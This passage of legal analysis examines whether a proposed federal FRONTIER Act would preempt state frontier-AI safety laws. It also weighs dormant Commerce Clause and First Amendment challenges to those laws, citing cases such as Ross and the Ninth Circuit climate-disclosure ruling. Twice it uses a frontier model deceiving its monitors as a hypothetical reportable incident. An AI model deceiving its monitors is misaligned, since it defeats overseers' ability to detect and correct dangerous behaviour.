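The wording favors the reading based on time, which would leave existing state laws in place. If Congress wanted to displace every state rule on these subjects, it could delete the word "new." A developer might reply that Congress meant to reach existing statutes because the ban covers enforcing state laws as well as adopting them. But the word "enforce" would still have a purpose if those statutes survived, because it would stop a state from applying a law it passed later in defiance of the ban.

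The sponsors appear to want the broader result. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A judge who considers congressional intent could find that persuasive. But many judges, including most of the current Supreme Court, give such documents little weight when they conflict with the statute's text, and a summary from one sponsor's office carries less authority than a committee report.

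Even the reading that spares existing laws would cause disputes. Illinois enacted its audit duty in 2026, but developers do not have to hire an auditor until 2028. If the FRONTIER Act passed in 2027, a developer could argue that the duty was new because it had not yet started. Illinois would answer that the law imposing it had already been enacted. New York would probably be unable to use its power to add reporting requirements by regulation. A state could still raise the fine for breaking an existing rule, because a larger penalty is not a new obligation.

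The reading that compares state and federal duties is also hard to apply to incident reporting. Illinois and the federal bill both require a report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Illinois could argue that its rule adds nothing new, but the developer would object that it still has to send the report to two more offices.

Congress could settle whether a bill preempts existing state laws by including a phrase such as "whether enacted before or after this Act." Without such a phrase, a developer should assume that those laws still apply until a court rules otherwise. If it wrongly assumes that they don't, it could face penalties of up to $3 million per violation in New York or Illinois.

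### Is a filing deadline "substantive"?

Lawyers usually distinguish substantive rules, which create duties, from procedural rules, which govern how to carry out or enforce them. A duty to report an incident is clearly substantive and a requirement that developers use a particular web form is clearly procedural, but a deadline falls between the two.

If California shortened its reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours after the FRONTIER Act passed, a court would probably treat the change as a new substantive obligation. The state could argue that it had changed only the timing of an existing duty, but the change could force a company to keep a response team on call every weekend, and missing the deadline would expose it to a fine. If deadlines did not count as substantive, a state could also demand reports within an hour, which would undo much of the uniformity that preemption is supposed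 to provide.

The existing deadlines are harder to judge because they are already part of the state duties. If those duties survive because of the word "new," their deadlines should too. California's 15-day deadline would then apply alongside the federal 72-hour deadline, and a developer could file both reports within 72 hours.

### Who counts as a developer?

Section 9 protects any entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, for its own use or someone else's. It excludes a company that is "solely a deployer," but the bill does not define that phrase. Section 9 has no computing or revenue threshold. A bank that retrains an open model to sort loan applications would be a developer under section 9, although it has no duties elsewhere in the bill.

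The bill defines catastrophic risk to cover only risks from a frontier developer's frontier model, so the transparency and audit provisions shouldn't stop a state from regulating smaller models. A state could, for example, require safety plans for models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. A developer would argue that Congress meant to cover all models, because section 9 refers to "an AI model," not a frontier model. The definition is the better guide, but the sponsors could have avoided the argument by writing "frontier model" throughout.

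The incident-reporting provision is broader, because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without requiring any link to catastrophic risk. If a state required chatbot companies to report cases in which adult users harmed themselves after talking to the chatbot, a company that built its own model could claim that section 9 barred the law, while a company that rented someone else's model would have to comply. The text allows this result, though it would be odd for a bill about catastrophic risk.

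The bill lets a new under secretary of commerce raise, but not lower, the computing threshold of 10^26 operations or the revenue and spending figures. Raising the computing threshold would release some developers from federal duties. It should also return their models to state control, because the models' risks would no longer meet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, but section 9 does not state this explicitly.

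### What the savings clauses would keep

Section 9(c) protects four kinds of state law.

States could still enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, such as negligence and consumer-fraud law. They could also regulate businesses and people that use AI, as long as the rules placed no substantive obligations on developers about how they develop, train, evaluate or release a model. A state could require a hospital to have a doctor check an AI diagnosis, but it could not use that law to make the model's developer publish its catastrophic-risk tests. If a company both builds and operates a chatbot, the same rule might count as either permitted regulation of use or preempted regulation of development.

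Laws specifically protecting minors would survive too, even if they applied directly to developers. Utah's failed HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish a public safety plan, and a child protection plan for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably use, according to Broadband Breakfast. If Utah passed the bill after the FRONTIER Act became law, the Act would probably preempt the public safety requirement but not the child protection one.

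Finally, states could set rules for the AI systems their own governments buy or use, which could give large states a way around the ban. California, for example, could refuse to buy from developers that do not publish a safety framework, and some developers might publish one to keep the state's business. A developer could object that a condition covering its whole business is regulation disguised as purchasing. The state would have a stronger case if the condition covered only the models it buys.

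The savings clause begins "Nothing in this section," so it applies only to section 9. Conflict preemption could therefore still defeat a lawsuit that the clause protects, as it did in the Honda airbag case. A developer facing a negligence suit could argue that a verdict against it would obstruct the federal licensing and audit system. "Nothing in this Act" would protect states and injured people much better.

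Section 5 of the bill would also displace state law directly, by making licensed verification organizations immune from suits over catastrophic harm caused by the models they assessed. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an organization carelessly approved a model that was later used to help poison a city's water, the victims could not sue it for negligence in state court. The savings clause would not help them, because the immunity is outside section 9.

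### The gap between state and federal duties

Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would take effect as soon as the bill became law. Most of the federal duties would begin later. Suppose the president signed the July text on March 1, 2027, and courts decided that "new" does not spare existing laws:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | State framework, incident-reporting and registration duties end. Federal transparency reports begin |
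| August 28, 2027 | Deadline for the Commerce Department to set up a channel for incident reports and write minimum requirements for frameworks |
| March 1, 2028 | Large developers must have published a framework, registered and hired an auditor |
| Late August 2028 or later | Very large developers must have hired a verification organization, one year after Commerce licenses the first one able to take clients |

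A developer could go a year without a legal duty to publish a safety framework or follow the one it had published. For example, it could break a promise about testing for bioweapons without violating any frontier-model law. Illinois's audits, due to begin on January 1, 2028, would never start. Under the federal law, developers would have until March 1, 2028, to hire an auditor.

The gap in incident reporting would be shorter but could be more serious. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours has no start date of its own, but developers must report through a channel that Commerce has 180 days to create, and Commerce could miss that deadline. Until the channel existed, a company whose model had deceived its monitors might have no federal office to tell. The separate duty to warn law enforcement within 24 hours would apply from the start, but only if the incident posed an imminent risk of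 death or serious injury.

Congress could close the gap by ending each state duty on the day its federal replacement takes effect. A floor would also close it if the revised text compared state laws with the federal duties in force at the time, because any state rule protects the public more than a federal rule that hasn't taken effect. If the text compared state laws with duties that start a year later, the gap could remain.

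### Who decides which law is "more protective"?

Trahan's revised bill would preempt only state laws less stringent than the bill itself, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. It would also require more incident reporting and impose new disclosure and audit rules on developers for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more advanced AI with few people involved.

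Suppose a state requires incident reports within 24 hours but no audits, while federal law allows 72 hours and requires a yearly audit. The developer must hire an auditor either way because the federal duty applies nationwide, so the dispute is only about the 24-hour deadline. If a court compares the laws rule by rule, the state's deadline survives because it is stricter. If it compares the laws as a whole, it might find the federal law more protective overall and strike down the deadline. The rule-by-rule comparison is more practical because judges would not have to weigh faster reporting against audits.

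Existing federal laws offer models for this. Federal health-privacy rules preserve state provisions that are "more stringent," define that term, and require a provision-by-provision comparison. Courts settle many of the disputes. The federal financial-privacy law lets states give consumers greater protection and assigns the comparison to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which can act on its own or in response to a petition. Trahan could assign the comparison to the under secretary of commerce. That would produce faster and more consistent decisions than lawsuits, but it would also let an administration hostile to state AI laws decide which of them survive.

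Some state rules would be hard for anyone to compare with the federal minimum. Requiring developers to publish detailed results of bioweapons tests would tell the public more, but it might also help someone planning an attack. New York requires developers to describe their safety procedures "in detail," and nobody could tell whether that is stricter than the federal minimum until Commerce wrote it. The revised bill should therefore define "more protective" subject by subject and keep state rules in force until someone with authority finds them weaker.

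### Prospects in the new Congress

H.R. 9925 will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. On December 1, Trahan was still revising the bill. The year-end defense bill is again attracting unrelated proposals, but the push that Lau and colleagues describe concerns exports of AI chips to China, not state AI laws.

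Democrats will control both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so another moratorium, or a bill that simply removes state laws, is very unlikely to pass. Trahan's floor isn't certain to pass either, because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, assuming every Democrat voted for it.

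Republican support for a floor is uncertain. The same six representatives backed the June draft and introduced the July bill: Democrats Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, and Republicans Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin. By November 18 the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes by December 1, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Houchin may be harder to persuade. She defended the June draft as an alternative to "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*), and a floor would leave much of that patchwork in place.

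Some conservatives object to preemption itself. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. These conservatives might prefer federal minimum standards that states could exceed over a limit on state rules, but they might also oppose the duties those standards would impose.

Outside Congress, the narrower July text won over some critics of the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had concerns about the draft but praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions," according to Capitol Releases. Trahan's office quoted nine organizations in support of the July bill. The trade group CCIA was not among them, and it has even less reason to support a federal floor.

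Trahan's bill will also compete with other proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for a mandatory kill switch, and Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require prompt reports of serious incidents. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator, will join the House in January with his own safety agenda, and he is unlikely to vote to abolish SB 53 unless a stronger federal law replaces it.

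In 2027, Congress will most likely debate several of these bills while the state laws stay in force. A compromise is possible because Democrats want federal safety duties and the White House wants uniform rules, but the election has strengthened the Democrats' position and given them less reason to trade away state authority. States may also act faster than Congress. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. If a federal bill passes later, there may be more than three state frontier-model laws by then.

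## Can a state regulate a model that was built in another state?

If Congress passes none of these bills, a developer can still argue that the Constitution already stops one state from regulating models built in another. The argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, the rule that limits state laws burdening interstate commerce. A 2023 Supreme Court decision about pork, National Pork Producers Council v. Ross, weakened that argument considerably. States can probably regulate a model that a company trains elsewhere and offers to their residents. Their legal case is weaker when nobody in the state uses the model.

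### The three tests

Courts ask whether a state law does any of the following:

- discriminate against out-of-state businesses in favor of local ones, which is almost always fatal;
- control conduct that takes place wholly outside the state;
- impose a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" compared with the law's local benefits.

The test for excessive burdens comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state before shipping them, so that buyers would know where the melons came from. The company would have had to build a $200,000 packing plant it did not need. The Supreme Court struck down the order, which applied to everyone but would have moved packing work into Arizona. Illinois would invite the same objection if it let only auditors with Illinois offices do its yearly audits.

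### What the pork case decided

In 2018, about 63% of voting Californians approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up or turn around. California imports almost all of its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. Two farm groups sued, estimating that compliance would raise farmers' production costs by 9.2% and require at least $290 million in new investment. They also claimed that even farmers who did not want to sell in California would have to comply, because processors cut up each pig and send the parts to many buyers.

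The farm groups conceded that Proposition 12 treated California and out-of-state farmers alike, but they asked for a nearly automatic ban on state laws with the "practical effect of controlling commerce outside the State." All nine Supreme Court justices rejected that rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The precedents that the groups cited concerned protectionist price rules, such as a New York law that stopped dairy farmers in other states from undercutting local ones. Justice Gorsuch wrote that many state laws, perhaps most, influence behavior elsewhere, including securities requirements, franchise laws and the registration of charities. These laws often make out-of-state organizations file or disclose information about their whole business. The frontier-model laws work in a similar way.

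The Court left limits on states' power to regulate beyond their borders. It distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which four justices objected to an Illinois corporate takeover law because it directly regulated transactions wholly outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state. Proposition 12, by contrast, covered only pork that companies chose to sell in California.

The justices split 5 to 4 over the *Pike* test, and the five who voted for California did not agree on why:

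| Justices | Can judges weigh this law's costs against its benefits? | Had the farm groups alleged a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | For California |
| Barrett | No | Yes | For California |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | For California |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back to the Ninth Circuit |

Six justices were willing to weigh the law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and five thought the farm groups had alleged a substantial burden. The groups lost because only four justices held both views.

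Justice Barrett's vote gives states a reason not to rely too heavily on *Ross*. She thought judges could not weigh Californians' moral objection to cruelty against economic costs. The frontier-model laws aim to prevent deaths and property damage, which courts have weighed against costs in truck-safety cases, so she might be willing to weigh the benefits and costs of these laws. A developer would still have to prove a substantial burden on interstate commerce first, and the industry's cost estimates do not measure the cost of safety plans or incident reports.

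### A developer in Seattle, a data center in Texas, a customer in New York

Suppose a company in Seattle earns $2 billion a year. It trains a frontier model in Texas and offers it on a website that people in New York, California and Illinois use.

The company would probably lose a discrimination claim. The thresholds depend on computing power and revenue, not location, and SB 53 applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all headquartered in California. New York and Illinois have fewer large developers of their own, but that does not prove discrimination. In 1978 the Court upheld Maryland's ban on oil producers running gas stations, even though every affected producer came from out of state.

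The test for conduct outside the state is harder to apply, because the laws regulate several kinds of conduct. All three require a transparency report when the company releases a model, and New York has an obvious interest in a release to New Yorkers. The safety framework, however, describes work done in Seattle and Texas, and the summaries of risk from internal use may concern a model that nobody outside the company has used. Illinois will also have an auditor check the company's work in Seattle.

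Suppose the company's unreleased model deceives its monitors in Seattle, and nobody in New York, California or Illinois develops or uses it. The company need not report the incident to New York, because the RAISE Act covers only models with some connection to the state. California's and Illinois's reporting duties have no such limit, so read literally they would require a report.

The California and Illinois laws are most open to challenge on this point. A developer could argue that a purely internal incident in Washington State resembles the out-of-state takeovers in *Edgar*. The states would answer that a model able to attack power grids can endanger their residents before its release, and that the developer does business with those residents. A California court could avoid the dispute by applying its usual presumption that state statutes don't apply to conduct outside the state. Even if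 the developer won, the ruling would probably remove only the duties for models with no connection to the state.

### Does one nationwide document regulate the whole country?

The company will write one framework for all its customers, because a safety plan for New Yorkers alone would make no sense. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), who work for the AI investor Andreessen Horowitz, argue that this is a constitutional weakness. They say that a state law of this kind compels speech about decisions made, tests run and data stored in other states, and that a company could not comply by disclosing only the risks in one state.

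New York requires the company to publish information. The company cannot split the document up by state, but that does not mean New York is regulating Texas, which remains free to require a different document or none. If having readers in other states counted as regulating those states, New York could not require a national company to publish anything.

The duty to follow the framework affects conduct in other states more directly. If the company promises to test whether every model can help with bioweapons and then skips a test in Texas, New York can fine it. But the company chose to make the promise, and New York would be punishing it for breaking a promise it had published to New Yorkers. Proposition 12 went further, since California decided how much room an Iowa farmer had to give a pig. The company would have a stronger case if a state dictated the test itself.

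### Do the states' duties actually conflict?

Conflicting state rules can greatly increase the burden on interstate commerce. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have a curved mudguard, while Arkansas required a straight one. The guard cost only about $30 per truck, but drivers had to stop for two to four hours to change it when they crossed the border. The Court struck down the Illinois rule.

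The frontier-model laws do not conflict in this way so far, because a developer can comply with all of them by following the strictest state's rule on each point. Doing so costs money, but in *Ross* a 9.2% rise in production costs was not enough to persuade a majority to let the case continue.

A developer has a better chance if it can prove that a duty damages the national market as well as raising the developer's own costs. Chief Justice Roberts drew that distinction in his Proposition 12 dissent, where he was troubled that farmers would have to change their methods even if they did not want to sell in California. He and three colleagues would only have let the lawsuit continue, though Perault and Ramaswamy write that the four would have struck down the law.

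### The critics' case, premise by premise

A pork producer can stop selling to California, but Perault and Ramaswamy argue that a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot stop other people from using the model in New York, and that users can easily get around a ban. RAISE covers models "deployed" in New York, so it might apply to a developer who never did business there.

This is the critics' best premise because it describes the involuntary compliance that worried Roberts. It is much weaker for a model that runs on the company's own servers, since the company can refuse customers by billing address or location. The statutes' thresholds also exempt most of the startups that Perault and Ramaswamy want to protect. A court could deal with the remaining cases by reading "deployed" to mean deployed by the developer.

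**A developer cannot train a separate model for each state.** Civitas Institute, a think tank in Texas, compares a model's training to a car's engine, which drivers can't swap at every state border. One training run can take three to four months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a few conflicting state rules on training could make it impossible to offer one model nationwide.

The comparison is fair, but none of the three laws prescribes how to train a model. Civitas was criticizing the original RAISE bill, which would have barred the release of some models. The amended version requires disclosure and reporting instead. The objection would be much more serious against a kill-switch requirement like the one under discussion in New York, since developers might have to build the switch into every copy of a model.

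Perault and Ramaswamy argue that the laws do little for residents because paperwork doesn't make a model safer and may take staff away from more ordinary safety problems. A malicious company could follow every procedure and still release a harmful product. Under *Pike*, a law with trivial benefits can fail even if its burden is moderate.

Nobody yet has good evidence on how much the frontier-model laws reduce risk. That uncertainty hurts the challenger more than the state, because the challenger has to show that the burden is *clearly* excessive. The laws also give residents a concrete benefit, because officials who learn of a dangerous incident within 24 hours can act on it. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote about the first RAISE bill and a California bill on automated decisions before SB 53 or the final RAISE Act became law.

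R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI involves interstate commerce and speech much more than older products did. That difference could justify federal legislation, but the paper does not say which test the state laws fail. Gorsuch's opinion in the pork case treated the needs of a national market as a reason to petition Congress. The Court has been stricter about state rules for trucks and trains, which carry other goods, and a developer could try to put AI models in the same category. The developer would then have to explain how publishing a safety plan delays interstate traffic.

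Some scholars have looked for a different constitutional basis. Frazier (2026), in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, argues that more than a century of Supreme Court decisions contain a principle against state obstruction that courts have never named. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* draws on the Import-Export Clause as well as the dormant Commerce Clause. Justice Kavanaugh also raised the Import-Export Clause in *Ross*, writing only for himself. A judge who adopted either theory would make new law soon after the Supreme Court urged "extreme caution" in this area.

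### The states' best defense

Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* makes the strongest general case for the states.

1. Courts once treated the internet as impossible to divide by state. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge struck down a New York law on online adult material because publishers could not tell where their readers were.
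2. Companies can now locate users and switch features on or off by state, so following one state's law no longer means redesigning a product for the whole country.
3. The Constitution does not treat differences between state laws as an injury. A challenger must prove that a particular law discriminates or burdens commerce excessively.

The third step is the most secure because it follows directly from *Ross*. The second step is true of a chatbot, but it helps the states less with a safety framework, which a company cannot sensibly vary by state. For the frontier-model laws, the states can answer more simply that companies do not need to vary their product by state because the laws do not require them to change it.

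The essay also relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. The Court discussed how much the internet had changed since the 1990s, which supports the essay's description of the technology. But it decided the case under the First Amendment, so the decision does not settle how the Commerce Clause applies to that technology.

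### How courts have ruled since 2023

Courts have not ruled on a dormant Commerce Clause claim against a state AI law. Challengers have won some neighboring cases and lost others.

In November 2023, a federal judge blocked Montana's ban on TikTok before it took effect. He found that it probably violated the Commerce Clause and the First Amendment, and that it intruded on foreign affairs. Montana had singled out one Chinese-owned company and tried to shut its service out of the state. The frontier-model laws do neither, so the ruling is of limited use to a developer challenging them.

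In 2025, the Eighth Circuit ruled against a Minnesota law that controlled the prices drug manufacturers charged wholesalers, even outside the state, if the drug later reached a Minnesota patient. According to American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), the court held that a state may not control the price of wholly out-of-state sales, even if it doesn't discriminate against anyone. The network, an industry group, acknowledges that the law is less clear for rules that regulate out-of-state conduct without setting prices, which would include the frontier-model laws. Civitas Institute also concedes that a few appeals courts apply the test only to price rules. But a developer could argue that RAISE resembles Minnesota's law, which followed a product through a chain of sales much as RAISE might follow an open model to a New York user.

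The closest precedent on disclosure favors the states. Two California laws require large companies that do business in the state to publish their greenhouse-gas emissions or climate-related financial risks, wherever in the country they arise. In February 2025, a federal judge in Los Angeles dismissed business groups' claim that the laws regulated beyond California's borders, but he let their First Amendment claim continue. A court would probably treat both arguments similarly if a developer challenged SB 53, although one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

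A company that sells the same product everywhere can still be sued in a particular state. Brandon Briskin, a Californian, bought clothes online and accused the payment company Shopify of tracking him without his consent. Shopify argued that it had not aimed its nationwide service at California. In April 2025 the full Ninth Circuit let him sue there because Shopify knew it was collecting data from a device in California. The case was about which courts could hear the claim, not about the Commerce Clause.

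Older decisions could still help developers challenge laws in New York and Illinois. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, wrote in 2003 that states could rarely regulate the internet without projecting their laws into other states. In 2017, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, struck down Indiana's security and equipment rules for out-of-state factories that made vaping liquid. A developer could compare those rules to the Illinois audit, though in Illinois the developer writes the plan that the auditor checks. Both decisions predate *Ross*, and lawyers would dispute how much of them survives.

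### How much the Justice Department relies on the theory

The Justice Department's January 2026 memorandum mentions the theory only in a phrase about state laws that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce." It does not name such a law or explain which test one would fail.

When the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado in April 2026, it did not repeat xAI's Commerce Clause claim. In *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) found that the government's complaint relied on equal protection and did not mention interstate effects. Under President Biden, the department had supported the farm groups' losing dormant Commerce Clause argument in *Ross*.

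The Senate's 2025 vote against a moratorium does not protect states from dormant Commerce Clause claims. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* calls it ironic that the Commerce Clause could still defeat laws that Congress had just declined to preempt. Courts require Congress to lift the clause's limits on states in unmistakably clear terms, and voting down a moratorium does not meet that standard. A federal law setting minimum standards could meet it by expressly allowing states to apply stricter rules to models built elsewhere.

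## Can a state make developers publish safety information?

A state can probably require a developer to publish facts about its own models and to report accidents to officials. It is much less clear that a state can make a developer publish a prediction of how much harm a model might do. The First Amendment limits forced speech as well as censorship, and a company can raise this objection wherever it builds its models, so a San Francisco developer could use it against California's own SB 53. The best evidence on how courts would respond is a Ninth Circuit ruling of November 9, 2026, which let California require companies to report their own greenhouse-gas emissions but blocked most of the state's other climate-disclosure rules. Nine days later, the same court heard xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's training-data law.

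### Three levels of scrutiny

Courts apply one of three levels of scrutiny to laws that force disclosure. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains these levels for legislators.

Courts start with strict scrutiny when the government tells a speaker what to say. The state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses.

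Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, which at its core is an offer to sell something. The test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertising that encouraged people to use more electricity. The law must directly advance a substantial state interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that injured clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline him for the omission. Under this test, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most laws they review this way.

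In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court made the lenient *Zauderer* test harder to use. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not cover the notice, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. Companies now argue that the test does not apply to a required statement, even a true one, if people disagree about its subject.

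The Ninth Circuit has applied that idea unevenly. In 2019, it upheld a Berkeley rule that required shops to warn customers about carrying a phone against the body. It later rejected cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical that forms when starchy food cooks. According to Jenner & Block's *Ninth Circuit Decision Foreshadows Major Blow to Prop 65 Acrylamide Claims*, the court considered the acrylamide warning controversial because reputable scientists disagreed about the risk.

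Scientists also disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so a developer could cite the acrylamide decision to argue against applying the lenient test. But the cancer warnings put the state's conclusion on a company's product, whereas the frontier-model laws let a developer describe the risk in its own words and say that it considers the risk remote.

Some judges would go further and limit *Zauderer* to laws that correct misleading advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold call this a minority view. If this view prevailed, the frontier-model laws would probably no longer qualify for the lenient test, because their main purpose is to prevent accidents. Other courts avoid the dispute by upholding laws that pass intermediate scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit has done this in its two most recent major disclosure rulings.

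### From social media reports to drug prices

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the social media company X challenged a California law that required platforms to report how they moderated content in categories the state chose. A trial judge had upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit blocked the reports under strict scrutiny because they required companies to address hate speech, racism, misinformation and similar subjects. The judges suggested that California could still require a platform to disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies.

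The same year, the court blocked another California law, which required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children and how they reduced those risks. The court applied strict scrutiny even though the reports would be confidential, because companies had to give opinions on what content was harmful to children. The ruling is a bad precedent for any state that requires a company to assess danger, even in a confidential report.

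Oregon had more success defending a drug-pricing law. Since 2018, the state has required manufacturers to explain price increases of 10% or more in a year on drugs costing at least $100 a month. They must report their costs, revenue and profits, and the factors behind the increase. The state publishes the reports online, except for trade secrets. A trial judge ruled for the manufacturers, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the decision in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). The court held that the reports were commercial speech because they contained economic information about particular drugs on the market, and that the law passed intermediate scrutiny.

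Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part and would have struck down several parts of the reporting requirement, including the explanation of pricing decisions, which he considered noncommercial speech. But he accepted the parts that cover a drug's prices, its total sales revenue and how long it has been on the market.

The Ninth Circuit also distinguished a report to a government agency from a statement a company must make directly to the public. Tax returns, chemical-use reports and medical-device accident reports all go to agencies, which often publish them. Other federal appeals courts have refused to presume that such reports are compelled speech subject to strict scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit gave several reasons to agree, but it upheld Oregon's law as a regulation of commercial speech. Incident reports to a state office fit well in the category of reports to agencies.

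### Why the climate ruling split in two

California's Scott Wiener wrote a 2023 climate law, SB 253, before he wrote SB 53. It covers about 1,971 companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, while a companion law, SB 261, covers about 2,675 with revenue above $500 million, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). The two laws require four kinds of disclosure:

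- Scope 1 emissions come from sources the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and trucks.
- Scope 2 emissions come from producing the electricity, heat or cooling it buys.
- Scope 3 emissions come from other businesses and people connected to it, such as suppliers and customers.
- SB 261 requires a report every two years on the financial risks that climate change poses to the company.

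Business groups had already lost their argument that the laws regulated beyond California's borders. On their First Amendment claim, a divided panel allowed the Scope 1 and 2 requirements but found the Scope 3 and financial-risk requirements probably unconstitutional.

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's majority opinion treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they contained facts about a company's own operations that mattered to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes her comparison of the reports to "product warnings in capital markets." Companies did not have to accept blame for their emissions or endorse the state's climate policy. The requirements passed intermediate scrutiny, so the court did not decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applied.

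The court also credited studies finding that mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%, which helped California. But the judges rejected the state's claim that the law was needed to prevent misleading environmental advertising. They found too little proof that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled people, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). A state that defends its frontier-model law as a way to prevent exaggerated safety claims should expect to need examples of such claims.

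The Scope 3 requirement failed because it concerned other people's conduct. A carmaker would have to ask thousands of suppliers for data or rely on industry averages, and the court thought neither method was accurate enough. It also found that the reports were too weakly linked to investors' decisions to count as commercial speech. The requirement then failed strict scrutiny because California had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduced emissions, and the state could have encouraged voluntary reports or published its own estimates.

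The financial-risk reports concerned the company itself, so they failed for a different reason. Morrison Foerster explains that companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage, and to judge how climate change should affect their business strategy. The court saw these as subjective judgments on a politically contested subject, made within a framework the state had set.

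California had anticipated this objection. At the January 2026 hearing, its lawyer said that SB 261 only required companies to report what they were doing about climate change, not what they thought of climate policy, according to Mondaq's *What's Next For SB 253 And SB 261?* (2026). That argument did not save the law. New York or Illinois would probably make the same argument for safety frameworks, so they would need to explain why AI is different from climate.

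Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked all of SB 253. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) summarizes his view that emissions figures do not become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful. If the Supreme Court adopted that view, a state could not defend a law requiring developers to publish safety plans merely by showing that customers want to read them.

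The ruling is preliminary. The parties had until November 23 to ask for a rehearing, unless the court extended the deadline, and the Supreme Court could take the case later. The trial judge must still decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3, even though the law contains a severability clause. If a court blocks part of a frontier-model law, that law's severability clause may not immediately settle whether the rest can stand either.

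### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of generative AI that Californians can use, without the computing threshold in SB 53. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, a developer must post a high-level description of:

- the general sources and characteristics of its training data;
- how the datasets relate to the system's purpose;
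- the approximate size of the data;
- whether the data includes copyrighted or licensed material;
- whether it includes personal or aggregate consumer information;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which computers generate.

A chatbot company might write that it trained its model on several billion public web pages, a licensed news archive and text produced by an older model. It would not have to publish the data itself.

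xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and asked for a preliminary injunction on January 16, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company, now called SpaceXAI, argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without payment and was too vague. U.S. District Judge Jesus Bernal heard argument on February 23 and denied the injunction on March 4.

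Bernal started with strict scrutiny, as Ninth Circuit precedent required for a direct public disclosure. He then found that the law probably regulated commercial speech, because the information would help people compare AI models on the market. xAI cited a legislative analysis to argue that California's real purpose was to root out certain kinds of bias in training data. Bernal answered that the passage about bias came from a supporter's testimony, and that the law neither required disclosures about bias nor was meant to change models' output.

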